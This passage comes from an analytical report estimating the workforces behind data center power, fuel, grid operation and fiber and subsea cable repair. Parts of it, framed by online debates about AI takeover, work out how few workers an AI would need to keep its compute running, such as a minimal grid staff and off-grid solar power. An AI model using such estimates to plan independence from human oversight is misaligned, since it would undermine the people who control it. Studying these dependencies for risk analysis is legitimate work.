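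Losing the grid connection would cut all of these times short. A reactor usually shuts down automatically when it can no longer send its power anywhere. Most wind and solar farms follow the grid's voltage and switch off if it disappears. If too many other plants stopped, the grid would fail, and even a working hydro plant would stop with it. The hydro plant would be easier to restart than a reactor, but the restored supply would still have to match demand.

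### Supplying a 1 GW data center

A data center that needs 1 GW at all hours needs more than 1 GW of generating capacity. A plant's *capacity factor* is its average output as a share of its maximum. Jenson and colleagues use 93% for nuclear and 23% for solar.

A nuclear plant with a 93% capacity factor needs about 1.08 GW of capacity to supply an average of 1 GW. At 544 staff per gigawatt, this takes about 585 people on site. EPA's equations give about 845, including contractors and off-site employees. A single reactor produces nothing during an outage, so the data center would need the grid or a second plant for those weeks. A site with two 1 GW reactors could refuel one while the other ran, and would employ about 1,200 people according to EPA's equations.

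On-site gas turbines need far fewer people. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe had installed 360 MW of turbines at the Texas campus by January 2026. It has ordered 29 turbines of one model, with a combined output of nearly 1 GW, but hasn't confirmed that all of them will go there. Each produces about 34 MW, so a 1 GW data center could run on 29 and keep four or five spares, for a total of about 1.15 GW.

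The staffing rate for combined-cycle plants would give these turbines a crew of about 48. Unlike those plants, the turbines have no steam system, which saves labor, but they have more engines to look after. EPA's rate for simple gas turbines gives 125 jobs, including some away from the plant. EPA's separate factor for jobs per unit of electricity would add about 450 if the turbines ran all year. That factor is probably too high for a data center, because it comes from turbines that ran less than 9% of the time and had high costs per unit of electricity. Crusoe's forecast of more than 100 workers for the first phase at Abilene also suggests a small crew, since it covered both the turbines and two data center buildings.

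Solar power needs the most equipment. Supplying 1 GW at a capacity factor of 0.23 takes 4.35 GW of panels, or about 4.8 GW if battery losses waste a tenth of the electricity. Sixteen hours of storage would take 16 GWh of batteries, or 4 GW of the usual four-hour type. This supply would still fall short in winter and during long cloudy spells, so the data center would need more panels or a backup.

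At 24 people per gigawatt, the panels need about 116 staff. Jenson and colleagues had no staffing data for batteries, but if batteries need as many people per gigawatt as the panels, the total is about 210. EPA's rate for solar gives nearly 1,400 jobs for the panels alone. EPA's data also include a count of the people operating and maintaining large US solar farms in 2019, which was 4,772, or about 129 per gigawatt. This rate is probably more realistic than either of the other two, and it means the panels need about 620 people, as many as the reactor.

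| Supply | Equipment for 1 GW | Staff inside the fence | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1.08 GW | 585 | 845 |
| On-site gas turbines | 1.15 GW | 48 | 125 |
| Solar with batteries | 4.8 GW of panels, 4 GW of batteries | 116 to 210 | 620 to 1,400, without batteries |

At the staffing rates forecast for Abilene, a 1 GW data center would itself employ 330 to 940 people. A nuclear plant could therefore double the workforce, while gas turbines would add much less, not counting the people who produce and deliver the gas.

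The order changes when the crew has to be as small as possible for a few weeks. Most solar maintenance can wait, and remote operators could run the farm with only a few people nearby to handle inverter and battery faults. Staffing two posts at the gas turbines around the clock would take four or five people working 84-hour weeks. The reactor would need at least eight or nine licensed operators under current rules, plus the unlicensed workers on each shift and enough mechanics to keep its cooling systems working.

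## The labor behind fuel supply

A gas turbine site needs few workers because other people produce the gas and send it through a pipe. Coal and nuclear plants also depend on fuel supply chains, but solar, wind and hydro plants do not. The IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* estimates that 8.5 million people worked in oil supply in 2024, 6.1 million in coal and 3.9 million in natural gas. Nuclear fuel and hydrogen together employed only about 100,000.

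These totals cover every use of each fuel, including in steel mills and kitchen stoves. They also include workers who build new wells and equipment. The IEA counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one.

### From the ground to the plant

About 61% of gas workers find, drill and operate wells. Gas can flow from a well under its own pressure for years, but somebody has to check the valves, and trucks often haul away the salty water that comes up with the gas. A processing plant then removes water and impurities, and compressor stations push the gas along the pipeline. Operators control many of these stations remotely, while mechanics travel between them. Pipelines and related facilities employ about 16% of gas workers. The other 23% handle liquefied gas or work for utilities that deliver gas to homes and businesses. A power plant on a main pipeline needs neither of these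 last two groups.

According to the IEA, roughly a third of oil and gas workers develop new production capacity. Many of them belong to the replacement workforce, because old wells decline and companies must drill new ones to keep output level. Drilling could stop for weeks with little effect on supply, but a longer halt would reduce it, because a shale well typically loses more than half its output in the first year.

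Coal needs more labor because people have to dig it up, crush it and move it as a solid. Dividing approximate coal output by the IEA's regional job counts gives 5,000 tonnes per worker per year in North America, 1,700 in China and 700 in India. World productivity has risen 34% since 2015, mainly through mechanisation, and some mines now use driverless trucks.

A 1 GW plant that burns 650 tons an hour needs about one 15,000-ton train a day. If the mine is 1,000 miles away and a two-person crew covers 130 miles per shift, the trains need about 55 crew members. Track workers, mechanics and dispatchers might bring the total to 165.

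Uranium goes through more steps, but in tiny quantities. After mining, a conversion plant turns it into a gas, and centrifuges enrich it, raising the share of the isotope that splits easily from 0.7% to 3–5%. A factory then presses the enriched uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods. The table shows the estimated labor needed to supply 1 GW for a year, using rough output rates based on the size of existing companies. Enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU).

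| Step | Needed per year | Output per worker per year | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 210 tonnes | 1 to 5 tonnes | 40 to 210 |
| Conversion | 210 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 5 |
| Enrichment | 150,000 SWU | 8,500 SWU | 18 |
| Fuel fabrication | 22 tonnes | 1 tonne | 22 |

The total is 85 to 255 people, and most of the uncertainty comes from the mine. US employment figures give a partial check. tEDmag's *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* reports 67,900 US workers in nuclear fuel and generation combined in 2024. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* reports that nuclear generation gained 2,300 jobs in 2025, or 4%, which implies about 57,500 in 2024. That leaves roughly 10,000 workers in fuel, or about 115 for each gigawatt of average output. This figure excludes most of the miners because the United States imports nearly all its uranium.

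### Workers per terawatt-hour

Comparing the fuels requires a common unit, since a plant turns only part of a fuel's heat into electricity:

```
workers per TWh = workers in fuel supply / (heat in yearly output, in TWh × plant efficiency)
```

The world's yearly coal output contains roughly 48,500 TWh of heat. If that heat were converted to electricity at 36% efficiency, the coal workforce of 6,100,000 would equal 6,100,000 / (48,500 × 0.36), or about 350 workers per terawatt-hour of electricity. The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). If coal supplied a third of that and power plants burned two-thirds of the coal, the result is similar, at 380 workers per terawatt-hour.

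Yearly gas output contains about 41,500 TWh of heat. Excluding workers in liquefied gas and local distribution, supplying gas to a 50%-efficient combined-cycle plant takes about 145 workers per TWh of electricity. For a 36%-efficient simple turbine, the figure is 200.

US figures are much lower. The US Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) counts 405,000 workers in the extraction of oil, gas, coal and nuclear fuel, and 57,800 on oil and gas pipelines. About 45,000 of the first group mine coal. The remaining workers in both groups, divided by the roughly 23,000 TWh of heat in US oil and gas, come to 18 per terawatt-hour. This assumes that oil and gas take equal labor per unit of energy.

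At 12,000 tons per miner per year, supplying US coal for the 1 GW load takes 475 miners, plus the 165 railroad workers. The department's figure of about 123,000 people who move energy commodities by truck, rail, air and water is less useful here, because the department divides transport workers among goods by the value of shipments. Coal is cheap for its weight, so this method probably undercounts the people who move it.

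The table compares these narrow US counts with the world averages. The narrow uranium figures come from the step-by-step estimate. The world figure is an upper limit because it includes hydrogen workers.

| Fuel | Narrow count per TWh | World average per TWh | Narrow count, 1 GW for a year | World average, 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 73 | 350 | 640 | 3,070 |
| Gas, simple turbine | 50 | 200 | 440 | 1,750 |
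| Gas, combined cycle | 36 | 145 | 320 | 1,270 |
| Uranium | 10 to 29 | up to 37 | 85 to 255 | up to 325 |
| Sun, wind, water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. The narrow and world figures differ partly because of mechanisation and partly because the IEA counts builders and equipment makers.

Counting fuel workers removes most of the advantage of on-site gas turbines. On the narrow count, the turbines would need about 490 people, including their crew of about 48. A nuclear plant would need between 670 and 840 people, including its 585 staff and the workers who supply its fuel, and a coal plant with its mine and trains would need about 810. At world-average productivity, the gas turbines would need about 1,800 people and the nuclear plant at most 910.

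AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025. If their electricity came from the world's average mix, their proportional share of fuel labor would be about 24,000 people. As with the grid, far more people than that must stay at work.

Fuel producers are slowly cutting their workforce. The US fuel sector employed 1,054,400 people in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *USEER 2025* (2025), and MyChesCo reports a loss of about 28,000 jobs in 2025. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* (2026) gives declines of 3% in petroleum and 4% in natural gas. At 4% a year, a workforce would take 17 years to halve. The IEA finds that current uses of AI don't significantly reduce the energy industry's need for technical workers in construction, operations and maintenance, most of whom do manual work.

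### Diesel and the refineries

Few large power plants burn oil, but the other fuels depend on it. Diesel runs the haul trucks in coal mines, the locomotives that carry the coal, and the trucks that serve gas wells. The trains for the 1 GW coal plant would burn about 280,000 barrels a year. At the world's average labor per barrel, producing that much takes about 65 people.

The IEA puts about 48% of oil workers in exploration and production, 16% in transport and 36% in refining. The refining share is about 3.1 million people, 40% of them in China and India.

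US refineries employ far fewer people for their output. Roughly 130 refineries employ about 65,000 people, or 500 each, and the average refinery can process about 140,000 barrels a day. Control room operators watch temperatures and pressures, and others walk the plant checking pumps and furnaces and taking samples. Filling 40 such posts would take 192 people on normal rotation. The other 300 or so employees are mechanics, laboratory staff, engineers, managers and office workers. Every few years, a refinery also brings in hundreds or thousands of contractors to overhaul part of the plant.

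Data centers need diesel mainly for backup generators. In a year with 20 hours of tests and outages, a 1 GW site would burn about 33,000 barrels, which would take about eight people a year to produce. A long outage would be much harder to supply. At 0.26 liters per kilowatt-hour, the site would burn 6.2 million liters a day, or about 39,000 barrels, nearly all the diesel an average US refinery makes in a day. Delivering it would take about 210 tanker loads a day, or 70 drivers making three trips each.

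### How long the stocks last

A power plant can keep running for a while after its fuel supply chain loses its workers, because some fuel is already in storage or on its way. The times below are typical for a plant that still has its own crew.

| Source | Stock | Time until a lack of new supply stops the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Pile beside the plant | 1 to 4 months |
| Gas | Pipeline and underground storage | Hours if the pipeline fails, weeks if only the wells stop |
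| Uranium | Fuel in the reactor | Up to 18 to 24 months |
| Diesel at a data center | Tanks on site | 1 to 2 days |
| Water | Reservoir | Depends on rain |
| Sun and wind | None needed | Never |

A coal plant's stockpile protects it against the loss of miners and train crews, but the plant would stop within about a day without the workers who move coal from the pile to the boiler.

Gas in the pipe runs out fastest. Suppose a data center's turbines draw on 60 miles of pipe three feet wide, and the pressure can fall from 60 to 40 atmospheres before they stop. The pipe then releases about 1.3 million cubic meters of gas. Simple-cycle turbines producing 1 GW burn about 260,000 cubic meters an hour, so the gas lasts five hours if nobody else uses it. Underground storage holds much more, about 40 days of average US consumption when it is full in autumn. But people have to run the storage sites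 and compressors, and each site can release a limited amount of gas a day.

Reactors run on fuel already loaded in their cores, so uranium miners could stop work for months without affecting the electricity supply. The fleet would run short of fuel gradually. If the 94 US reactors each refuel every 18 months, about five need new fuel each month, and the first of these would already have it. Those without new fuel could keep running for a while at falling power.

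The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 had cut world supply by 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic meters of gas by November, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* reports that the IEA coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks in March. That equals 20 days of the strait's former oil traffic, or a seventh of the oil lost by November. Other supplies and lower consumption had to make up the rest. The economy kept running, but fuel workers elsewhere were still working, so the crisis is weak evidence of what would happen if workers were lost everywhere at once.

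### Gas needs electricity too

Many pipeline compressors burn some of the gas they move, but others run on electric motors. Many pumps and processing plants in the gas fields also run on electricity. A power failure can therefore cut the gas supply to the power plants needed to restore electricity.

In February 2021, severe cold in Texas froze equipment at gas wells, processing plants and power stations just as demand for heating rose. Icy roads kept crews from reaching wells to thaw valves or haul away water. On February 15, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut power to customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and the cuts eventually reached 20 GW. Utilities cut power to some gas facilities because many gas companies had not registered them as critical. Gas output fell further, and more power plants ran short of fuel.

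Texas gas production dropped by almost half. Power cuts caused perhaps a fifth of the decline and freezing caused more, so the feedback worsened a crisis that had already begun. The grid came within about five minutes of a collapse that could have taken weeks to repair.

Utilities can reduce the danger by keeping power on at gas facilities, but first someone has to identify the circuits that supply them. A Texas data center with on-site gas turbines can disconnect from a failing grid and still lose its fuel, unless the wells, processing plants and compressors that deliver its gas have backup power too.

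## Grid control rooms and line crews

Most large data centers take at least part of their electricity from a grid. In the United States, about 8,600 people direct the flow of power from control rooms, and more than 150,000 build and repair the lines and substations.

### What a control room does

PJM operates the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its operators watch 88,000 miles of transmission lines for overloads and tell power companies when to raise or lower output, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026).

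Supply has to match demand from second to second because the wires store almost no energy. In North America, generators turn in step at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). If a power plant fails, the others slow down, at first by

```
Hz lost per second = 60 × lost power / (2 × energy stored in spinning machines)
```

Suppose a grid carries 100 GW and its machines store 500 gigawatt-seconds. Losing a 1 GW plant lowers the frequency by 0.06 Hz a second. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz in about 12 seconds. Relays start cutting off customers at roughly that level. To prevent this, turbines automatically open their valves within seconds, and a central computer sends new output targets to selected plants every few seconds.

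People mostly make the slower decisions:

| Task | What is automatic | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing, over seconds | Turbine controls and computer signals | Step in if the signals fail |
| Dispatching plants, over minutes to a day | Software finds the cheapest mix of plants | Approve plant starts, call up reserves, correct bad forecasts |
| Clearing faults | Relays disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second and often try it again | Decide what to do with a line that stays off |
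| Preventing overloads | Software simulates the loss of each line and plant | Choose which plants to adjust or lines to switch |
| Switching for repairs | Motors open and close many of the breakers | Write the switching orders and confirm that a line is dead before a crew touches it |
| Restarting after a blackout | Very little | Nearly everything |

When a line fails, its power immediately moves to neighboring lines, so overloads can spread. Operators therefore keep flows low enough for the grid to survive the loss of any one line or plant. When they expect a line to overload, they usually reduce generation at one end of the crowded route and raise it at the other.

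To restart a grid after a total blackout, operators begin with a few plants that can start on their own batteries or diesel engines, often hydro plants. They send power along one line to a larger plant, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand doesn't exceed supply. Finally, they match the frequencies of the restored areas and connect them. Spain took about 16 hours to restore its grid after the blackout of April 2025, with help from France and Morocco. The batteries that work a substation's breakers often last only about eight hours, so in a longer blackout technicians may have to visit substations before operators can switch the breakers remotely.

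AI systems could plausibly take over much of the desk work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* names rerouting power during an outage as a task that suits automation. The Bureau still expects employers to need some dispatchers for a complex grid, and projects 8,700 of these jobs in 2035, slightly more than today.

### How many people work in control rooms

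PJM runs two control rooms in parallel, and each can take over from the other. A bulletin from PJM (2023) requires each room to have at least one generation dispatcher, who balances supply and demand, and one power dispatcher, who watches the lines. It also describes a shift supervisor, a reliability engineer and a master coordinator, who forecasts demand and schedules plants. If one person at a time fills each of those three jobs around the clock, the minimum across both rooms is seven posts.

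PJM's operators spend eight weeks a year in training. If they lose another 12% of their time to holidays and illness, staffing one post around the clock takes 5.8 people, and staffing seven takes about 41. The usual crew is probably larger than seven. A large system operator in the US or Europe might have 10 to 20 people on shift, which would take 58 to 116 employees at the same rate. The big American system operators employ roughly 1,000 people each, but most of them plan new lines, run electricity markets or maintain software. The markets could close in an emergency, but the control room would still need people to fix its computers.

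PJM's own operators are a small part of the control workforce in its region. PJM serves about a fifth of the US population, and a proportional share of the country's 8,600 dispatchers would be about 1,700 people. Most of them work for utilities, which operate the breakers and run the local lines. At 4.8 people per post, the 8,600 dispatchers fill about 1,800 posts nationwide.

Operators of the high-voltage grid need a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards. Unofficial counts put the number of certified operators in North America above 10,000. These counts are plausible compared with the US figure because they include Canadians and probably some supervisors and trainers, although many local dispatchers don't need the certificate.

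Longer hours can reduce the number of operators a control room needs. PJM switched to two 12-hour shifts a day early in the pandemic, according to Power Magazine, and some other control rooms housed their crews on site.

### Line, substation and tree crews

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 131,070 power-line installers and repairers in May 2025, and 20,720 people who repair electrical equipment in power plants and substations, including the relays that detect faults. Some of the equipment repairers work at power plants and may already be included in the plants' staffing figures.

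There seems to be no official count of the tree crews that keep branches off power lines. Asplundh, the largest contractor, employs more than 30,000 people, most of whom do this work, so the national total may be about 50,000. Adding the dispatchers brings the grid's direct workforce to about 210,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* found 57,100 line workers in the electric power industry, or 14.5% of its employees. The whole industry therefore employed about 394,000 people, including power plant crews, engineers and billing staff.

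Line workers test circuits to find a fault, reach it from a bucket truck or by climbing, and replace damaged wires, poles or switches. Remote sensors and aerial inspections help them find problems, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, but they make the repairs by hand, near high voltage. Training takes years. Construction contractors, who build new lines and repair old ones, employ about 30% of line workers.

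Most of these people contribute little directly to a large data center's supply, because it usually connects straight to the transmission network. The US has roughly 5.5 million miles of local distribution lines and only about 600,000 miles of transmission lines. If 10–20% of line and tree workers look after transmission, they and all the dispatchers and substation technicians total 47,000 to 66,000 people. The country uses about 4,400 TWh a year, so a 1 GW data center's share of that workforce, in proportion to its electricity use, is 95 to 130 people. Including local lines would raise the share to about 420, though the people who actually keep the data center's supply running number in the thousands.

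### Ordinary faults and storms

Outside major storms, the average US customer loses power about once a year, for around two hours in total. The US has roughly 165 million customers, so if a typical fault cuts off 100 of them, crews deal with about 4,500 faults a day, nearly all on local lines.

Transmission lines need far fewer repairs. At an assumed rate of one lasting fault per 100 miles a year, PJM's network would have about 880 a year, or two or three a day. If each takes six people two days, the repairs would occupy the equivalent of 48 full-time workers. But PJM's territory covers 369,000 square miles, so placing a six-person crew within about 100 miles of most faults would take at least 12 crews, or 72 people. Routine inspection, tree cutting and substation work would require many more.

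The transmission network has also become more reliable. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. A better average doesn't rule out a collapse, however. In March 2026, the head of NERC included Winter Storm Fern in a group of "observed and close call reliability events" (Robb, 2026).

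Large storms need many times the normal repair workforce in one place. Utilities send crews to each other under mutual-aid agreements, and contractors send more:

| Hurricane | Customers who lost power | Workers | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beryl, July 2024 (Houston's main utility) | 2.2 million | up to about 15,000 | 11 days |
| Helene, September 2024 | about 6 million | about 50,000 | Mostly 1 to 2 weeks, longer in the mountains |
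| Milton, October 2024 | more than 3 million | about 50,000 | Mostly within a week |

These are approximate figures, and the workers include tree cutters, damage inspectors and support staff as well as line workers.

A smaller workforce could do the same repairs more slowly. If 50,000 people worked an average of eight days after Helene, the repairs took 400,000 person-days, which would take 5,000 people 80 days. A minimum workforce serving only data centers could skip most of this work, since much of the damage was to lines to homes. It would still need spare parts, and new transformers can take years to arrive.

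### What fails first

In online debates about AI takeover, some people expect the grid to collapse within days if humans disappear. How long it would last depends on which workers are missing. These rough estimates assume that fuel and communications still work:

| Missing workers | First serious problem | Time until a widespread blackout |
|---|---|---|
| All grid and power plant workers | Too few plants start when demand rises | Hours to a few days |
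| Control-room operators only | Nobody corrects an overload or a high voltage | Hours on a bad day, days to weeks in mild weather |
| Line and substation crews only | Local outages, then the loss of backup routes | Weeks to months, or sooner after a big storm |
| Tree crews only | More lines touch branches each summer | One to three years |

The blackout of August 2003 shows how quickly trouble can develop when operators can't see it. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without its operators noticing. Less than an hour later, a high-voltage line sagged into a tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Other lines then failed as they took on its power, and by 4:13 p.m. about 50 million people in the US and Canada had lost electricity. The afternoon was warm and a nearby power plant had already shut down, so the two hours between the alarm failure and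 the blackout are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Automatic equipment would slow some collapses. When the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect customers in stages, typically up to 25–30% of demand. This could keep the rest of the grid running after the loss of a few plants, but in an untended grid nobody would reconnect those customers or start replacement plants. A failing grid can also break into *islands*, areas where local supply happens to match local demand. Part of western New York kept its power in the 2003 blackout this way because it had large hydro plants. A data center inside such an island might also stay on.

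Losing only the line crews would affect a data center with two separate supply lines more slowly. If each line is 30 miles long, it would fail about once every 3.3 years at the same assumed fault rate. Without repairs, both would be out after five years on average. That estimate is optimistic because one storm can bring down both lines, and faults in the substations and power plants behind them would also go unrepaired.

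### A grid that has lost most of its customers

If most people died, refrigerators, air conditioners and lights would keep drawing power until something cut their supply, while factories and trains would stop much sooner. Electricity demand would fall over the following weeks as local lines failed, and the data centers would become a larger share of what was left.

Lower demand would reduce the risk of overloads, because the lines would carry little power and several could fail before the rest reached their limits. Repair crews could also abandon most local lines, and fewer power plants would need fuel.

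Controlling voltage would become harder. A transmission line raises the voltage when it carries little power and lowers it when it carries a lot. The crossover is around 400 MW for a typical 345-kilovolt line. Operators can lower the voltage by switching on equipment that absorbs reactive power, having generators absorb it, or disconnecting some lines, which removes backup routes. High voltage helped cause the Iberian blackout of April 2025. As the voltage rose, protective systems disconnected power plants, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

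Balance would also be harder to maintain, because fewer spinning machines would be running. If the 100 GW grid in the earlier example shrank to 20 GW and its stored energy shrank in proportion, the frequency would fall five times as fast after the loss of a 1 GW plant and reach 59.3 Hz in about two seconds. In spring 2020, Britain's grid operator paid the Sizewell B nuclear plant to halve its output, partly because losing such a large unit would have been harder to handle while demand was unusually low.

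Data centers can also upset the balance themselves. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centers switched to backup power, removing 1,500 MW of demand from the grid within seconds. The voltage rose too high, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. PJM's region had plenty of other customers, but on a grid that served mainly data centers, the same loss could cause a blackout. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's John Moura saying that system operators already face demands they "were never originally designed to" meet at this scale and pace.

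A grid that still serves a population can cut off some homes in an emergency to save the rest of the system, but it also needs far more line workers. If people could choose which parts to keep, a much smaller grid might be easier to staff than either a full one or an abandoned one. For example, a grid with five 1 GW data centers, a few power plants and 500 miles of transmission lines would have about five lasting faults a year. Ten line workers, six substation technicians, five tree cutters and three control-room posts would come to about 35 people on normal rotation, not counting the plants' own crews. Ten line workers could not quickly repair the damage from a storm that knocked down a dozen towers.

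### Data centers with their own power

A data center that generates all its electricity on site doesn't depend on distant line crews or a regional control room. Its own electricians can maintain the short cables between the generators and the servers. Someone, or some software, still has to match the site's power supply to its demand, and staffing one or two control posts would take five to ten people.

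A small system, however, has little stored energy to absorb a disturbance. Suppose a 1 GW site has 34 gas turbines of 34 MW each, which together store 4.6 gigawatt-seconds of energy as they spin. Losing one turbine would lower the frequency by about 0.2 Hz a second, which the others could probably correct. But chips that train an AI model work in step, so their power use can rise or fall together. If it suddenly dropped by 300 MW, the frequency would rise by about 2 Hz a second. The site would therefore need batteries or software to smooth the chips' demand, and people to maintain any batteries.

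The site also gives up the grid's shared reserves. A utility can replace a failed plant's output with power from hundreds of other plants, while an isolated site has only its own spares. The site must also be able to restart on its own after a complete shutdown. If it burns gas, it still depends on workers along the pipeline.

Solar panels with batteries avoid both the pipeline and the transmission lines. In the same online debates, others argue that an AI could survive without the grid by running chips and a few robots from salvaged panels. This is plausible for a small number of chips because panels can last for decades, but ordinary home systems shut down when the grid fails, so somebody would have to rewire them. It is much harder at 1 GW, because the 4.8 GW of panels would cover about 40 square miles and repair crews would have to maintain a private network of cables, transformers and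 switches.

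## Keeping fiber and subsea cables working

A data center that generates its own power could keep computing after losing every outside data link, but most AI systems serve people and machines elsewhere. Their traffic travels through fiber cables, which carry data as pulses of light in thin strands of glass. Crews on land and at sea repair those cables.

### Which AI work needs long-distance links

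| Task | Needs a distant link? | Rough capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Training or running a model inside one campus | No | None |
| Controlling a power plant on the same site | No | None |
| Sending commands to a distant dam or substation | Yes | Kilobits per second |
| Guiding a distant robot by video | Yes | Megabits per second for each robot |
| Copying a model to another site | Occasionally | Depends on the deadline |
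| Training one model across several campuses | Yes | Up to terabits per second |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second and about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. Two campuses that exchanged that much data every ten seconds during training would need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. They would need far less bandwidth with a training method that combines their results less often.

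An AI with its data centers, power plants and robots on one continent could run its existing equipment without subsea cables. It would probably need the cables again to replace its chips, because chip factories and the engineers who support them remotely are on different continents. It would also need land fiber unless its machines were all on one site or close enough to share private cables.

### How a ship repairs a subsea cable

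*The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) counts more than 570 subsea cables, which provide over 99% of the data capacity between continents. Each is about as thick as a garden hose. Long cables contain repeaters that amplify the light. Stations on shore power the repeaters through a conductor inside the cable.

About half of all faults are *shunt faults*, in which damaged insulation lets current leak into the sea while the fibers stay intact. Engineers on shore locate the leak by measuring the voltage drop, as Singtel (2020) explains. If the conductor has a resistance of 1 ohm per kilometer and carries 1 amp, a drop of 300 volts puts the leak 300 km away, ignoring the repeaters. To find a broken fiber, they send a pulse of light down it and time the reflection. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass, so a reflection that returns after 3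 milliseconds comes from a break 300 km away.

The cable's owner may then need permission from the country whose waters the ship will enter. Australia asks only for notice, according to Digital Watch's *Panel 2* (2026), a report on an industry panel. Other countries take much longer. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* reports that repair times have doubled since 2012 because of regulations and permits, and that the longest delay was 947 days. Governments could waive permits in an emergency, which would speed up repairs without adding ships or crews.

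A repair ship on standby can usually leave within a day. It collects spare cable and repeaters from a depot and takes seven to eight days on average to reach the fault. TeleGeography's *Repairing a Damaged Submarine Cable* describes a typical voyage, in which a French ship picked up spares in Portland, England, and arrived at the fault eight days after leaving France.

At the site, the crew drags a hook called a grapnel across the seabed to catch the cable. A cable in deep water has too little slack to reach the surface in one piece, so the crew cuts it on the seabed and raises one end. They test the cable from that end to the shore, seal the end and leave it attached to a buoy. Then they raise the other end, cut off the damaged length and join on spare cable. Finally, they sail back to the buoy and join the spare cable to the first end.

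Specialists called jointers fuse the fibers, reconnect the conductor and mold new insulation around it. One joint takes a day or two, according to IUMI's *Subsea cable and damage claims*, a guide from the marine insurance industry. Engineers on shore test the whole cable before it returns to service. In shallow water, the crew may use an underwater robot to bury the repaired section.

Singtel says a damaged subsea cable is usually out of service for three weeks. Repairs take longer when several cables fail together and ships are scarce. After an undersea landslide damaged four cables off West Africa on March 14, 2024, the repair ship *Léon Thévenin* sailed from Cape Town and arrived on March 29 to fix one of them. Global Voices' *The maritime crews keeping Africa connected to the internet* (2024) reports that crews finished repairing the last of the four on May 11, 58 days after the breaks.

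### Ships and their crews

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that subsea cables have 150 to 200 faults a year. People accidentally cause 70–80% of them, mainly through fishing and ships' anchors. Constable and colleagues find that repairs averaged 200 a year from 2015 to 2024, even though total cable length grew by half. Deeper burial probably helped prevent faults. Fishing gear usually digs no more than about 60 centimeters into the seabed, and crews now bury most new cables at least a meter deep where fishing is common.

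The same study counts 62 ships that lay or repair telecom cables. Nineteen are under contract as dedicated repair ships, 26 lay new cables, and the rest switch between the two. Its list of individual ships labels 22 as maintenance vessels, with an average age of 31.5 years. Six of these have passed the usual service life of 40 years, and the oldest is 54. An article excerpted by Longreads puts the whole fleet at 77 ships but also counts 22 designated for repair.

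There seems to be no official count of the people who work on these ships. Constable and colleagues note that each repair ship needs two full crews. The Japanese repair ship *Ocean Link* had about 50 people aboard in 2011, so 22 ships of that size, with two crews each, would employ about 2,200 people, plus reserves and depot staff. If each crew includes five jointers, the world's repair ships depend on only about 220 jointers. Gibson's *Connected by Sea* reports a chronic shortage of workers in the industry.

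A smaller fleet could do the same work. Constable and colleagues estimate that the world needed at least 16 repair ships in 2025, each working up to 210 days a year. Their model includes 212 repairs that year, so each repair takes about 16 ship-days and one ship can complete about 13 a year. Those 16 ships would need about 1,600 crew members. According to the industry panel, a few problem cables take up half the world's repair capacity. If those cables were abandoned, about eight ships and 800 crew members would be enough, provided the ships could still reach the remaining cables in reasonable time.

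Keeping five cables across the Atlantic would take fewer still. At the world average of 0.35 faults per cable per year, they would need about two repairs a year. One ship with 100 people could handle that, and a second could take over if it broke down. East and Southeast Asia would be harder to serve with so few ships, because the Northwest and Southwest Pacific account for 56% of the repairs in the model.

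### Land fiber

Excavators cause most serious damage to land fiber. Fires, floods, rodents, vandals and vehicles that hit poles also break cables. A common rule of thumb, based on old US data, is three cuts a year per 1,000 miles of long-distance route and 13 per 1,000 miles in cities. The true rate today could easily be half or double that.

A repair crew finds the break with a light pulse, drives to it, and digs up the cable or reaches it from a bucket truck. Replacing a damaged length of a 288-fiber cable takes 576 splices, because each fiber must be spliced at both ends. At five minutes per splice, that is 48 hours of work for one splicer. A machine that fuses 12 fibers at once in ten minutes cuts this to eight hours.

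The United States has roughly 250,000 telecommunications technicians. Most connect homes and businesses, maintain local lines or service equipment, so they do little to keep the links between data centers working.

Long-distance fiber also needs amplifiers about every 50 miles. Land amplifiers can't draw power through the cable as subsea repeaters do, so the small huts that house them usually take electricity from local distribution lines. The huts have batteries for several hours and often a generator with fuel for a few days. Reducing the grid to a minimum by abandoning local lines would therefore cut off the fiber too, unless someone kept the lines to the huts working or fitted the huts with solar panels and larger batteries.

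If 10,000 miles of fiber connected the main AI campuses in the United States, the network would have about 200 amplifier huts and suffer about 30 cuts a year. One four-person repair crew for every 500 miles would require 80 people, most of whom would be waiting for a fault at any given time. If each hut needed a technician for one day a month, 11 people could maintain them all, and two control-room posts would need about ten more. The total is around 100 people, fewer than the crews of two repair ships.

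### How the network would shrink without repairs

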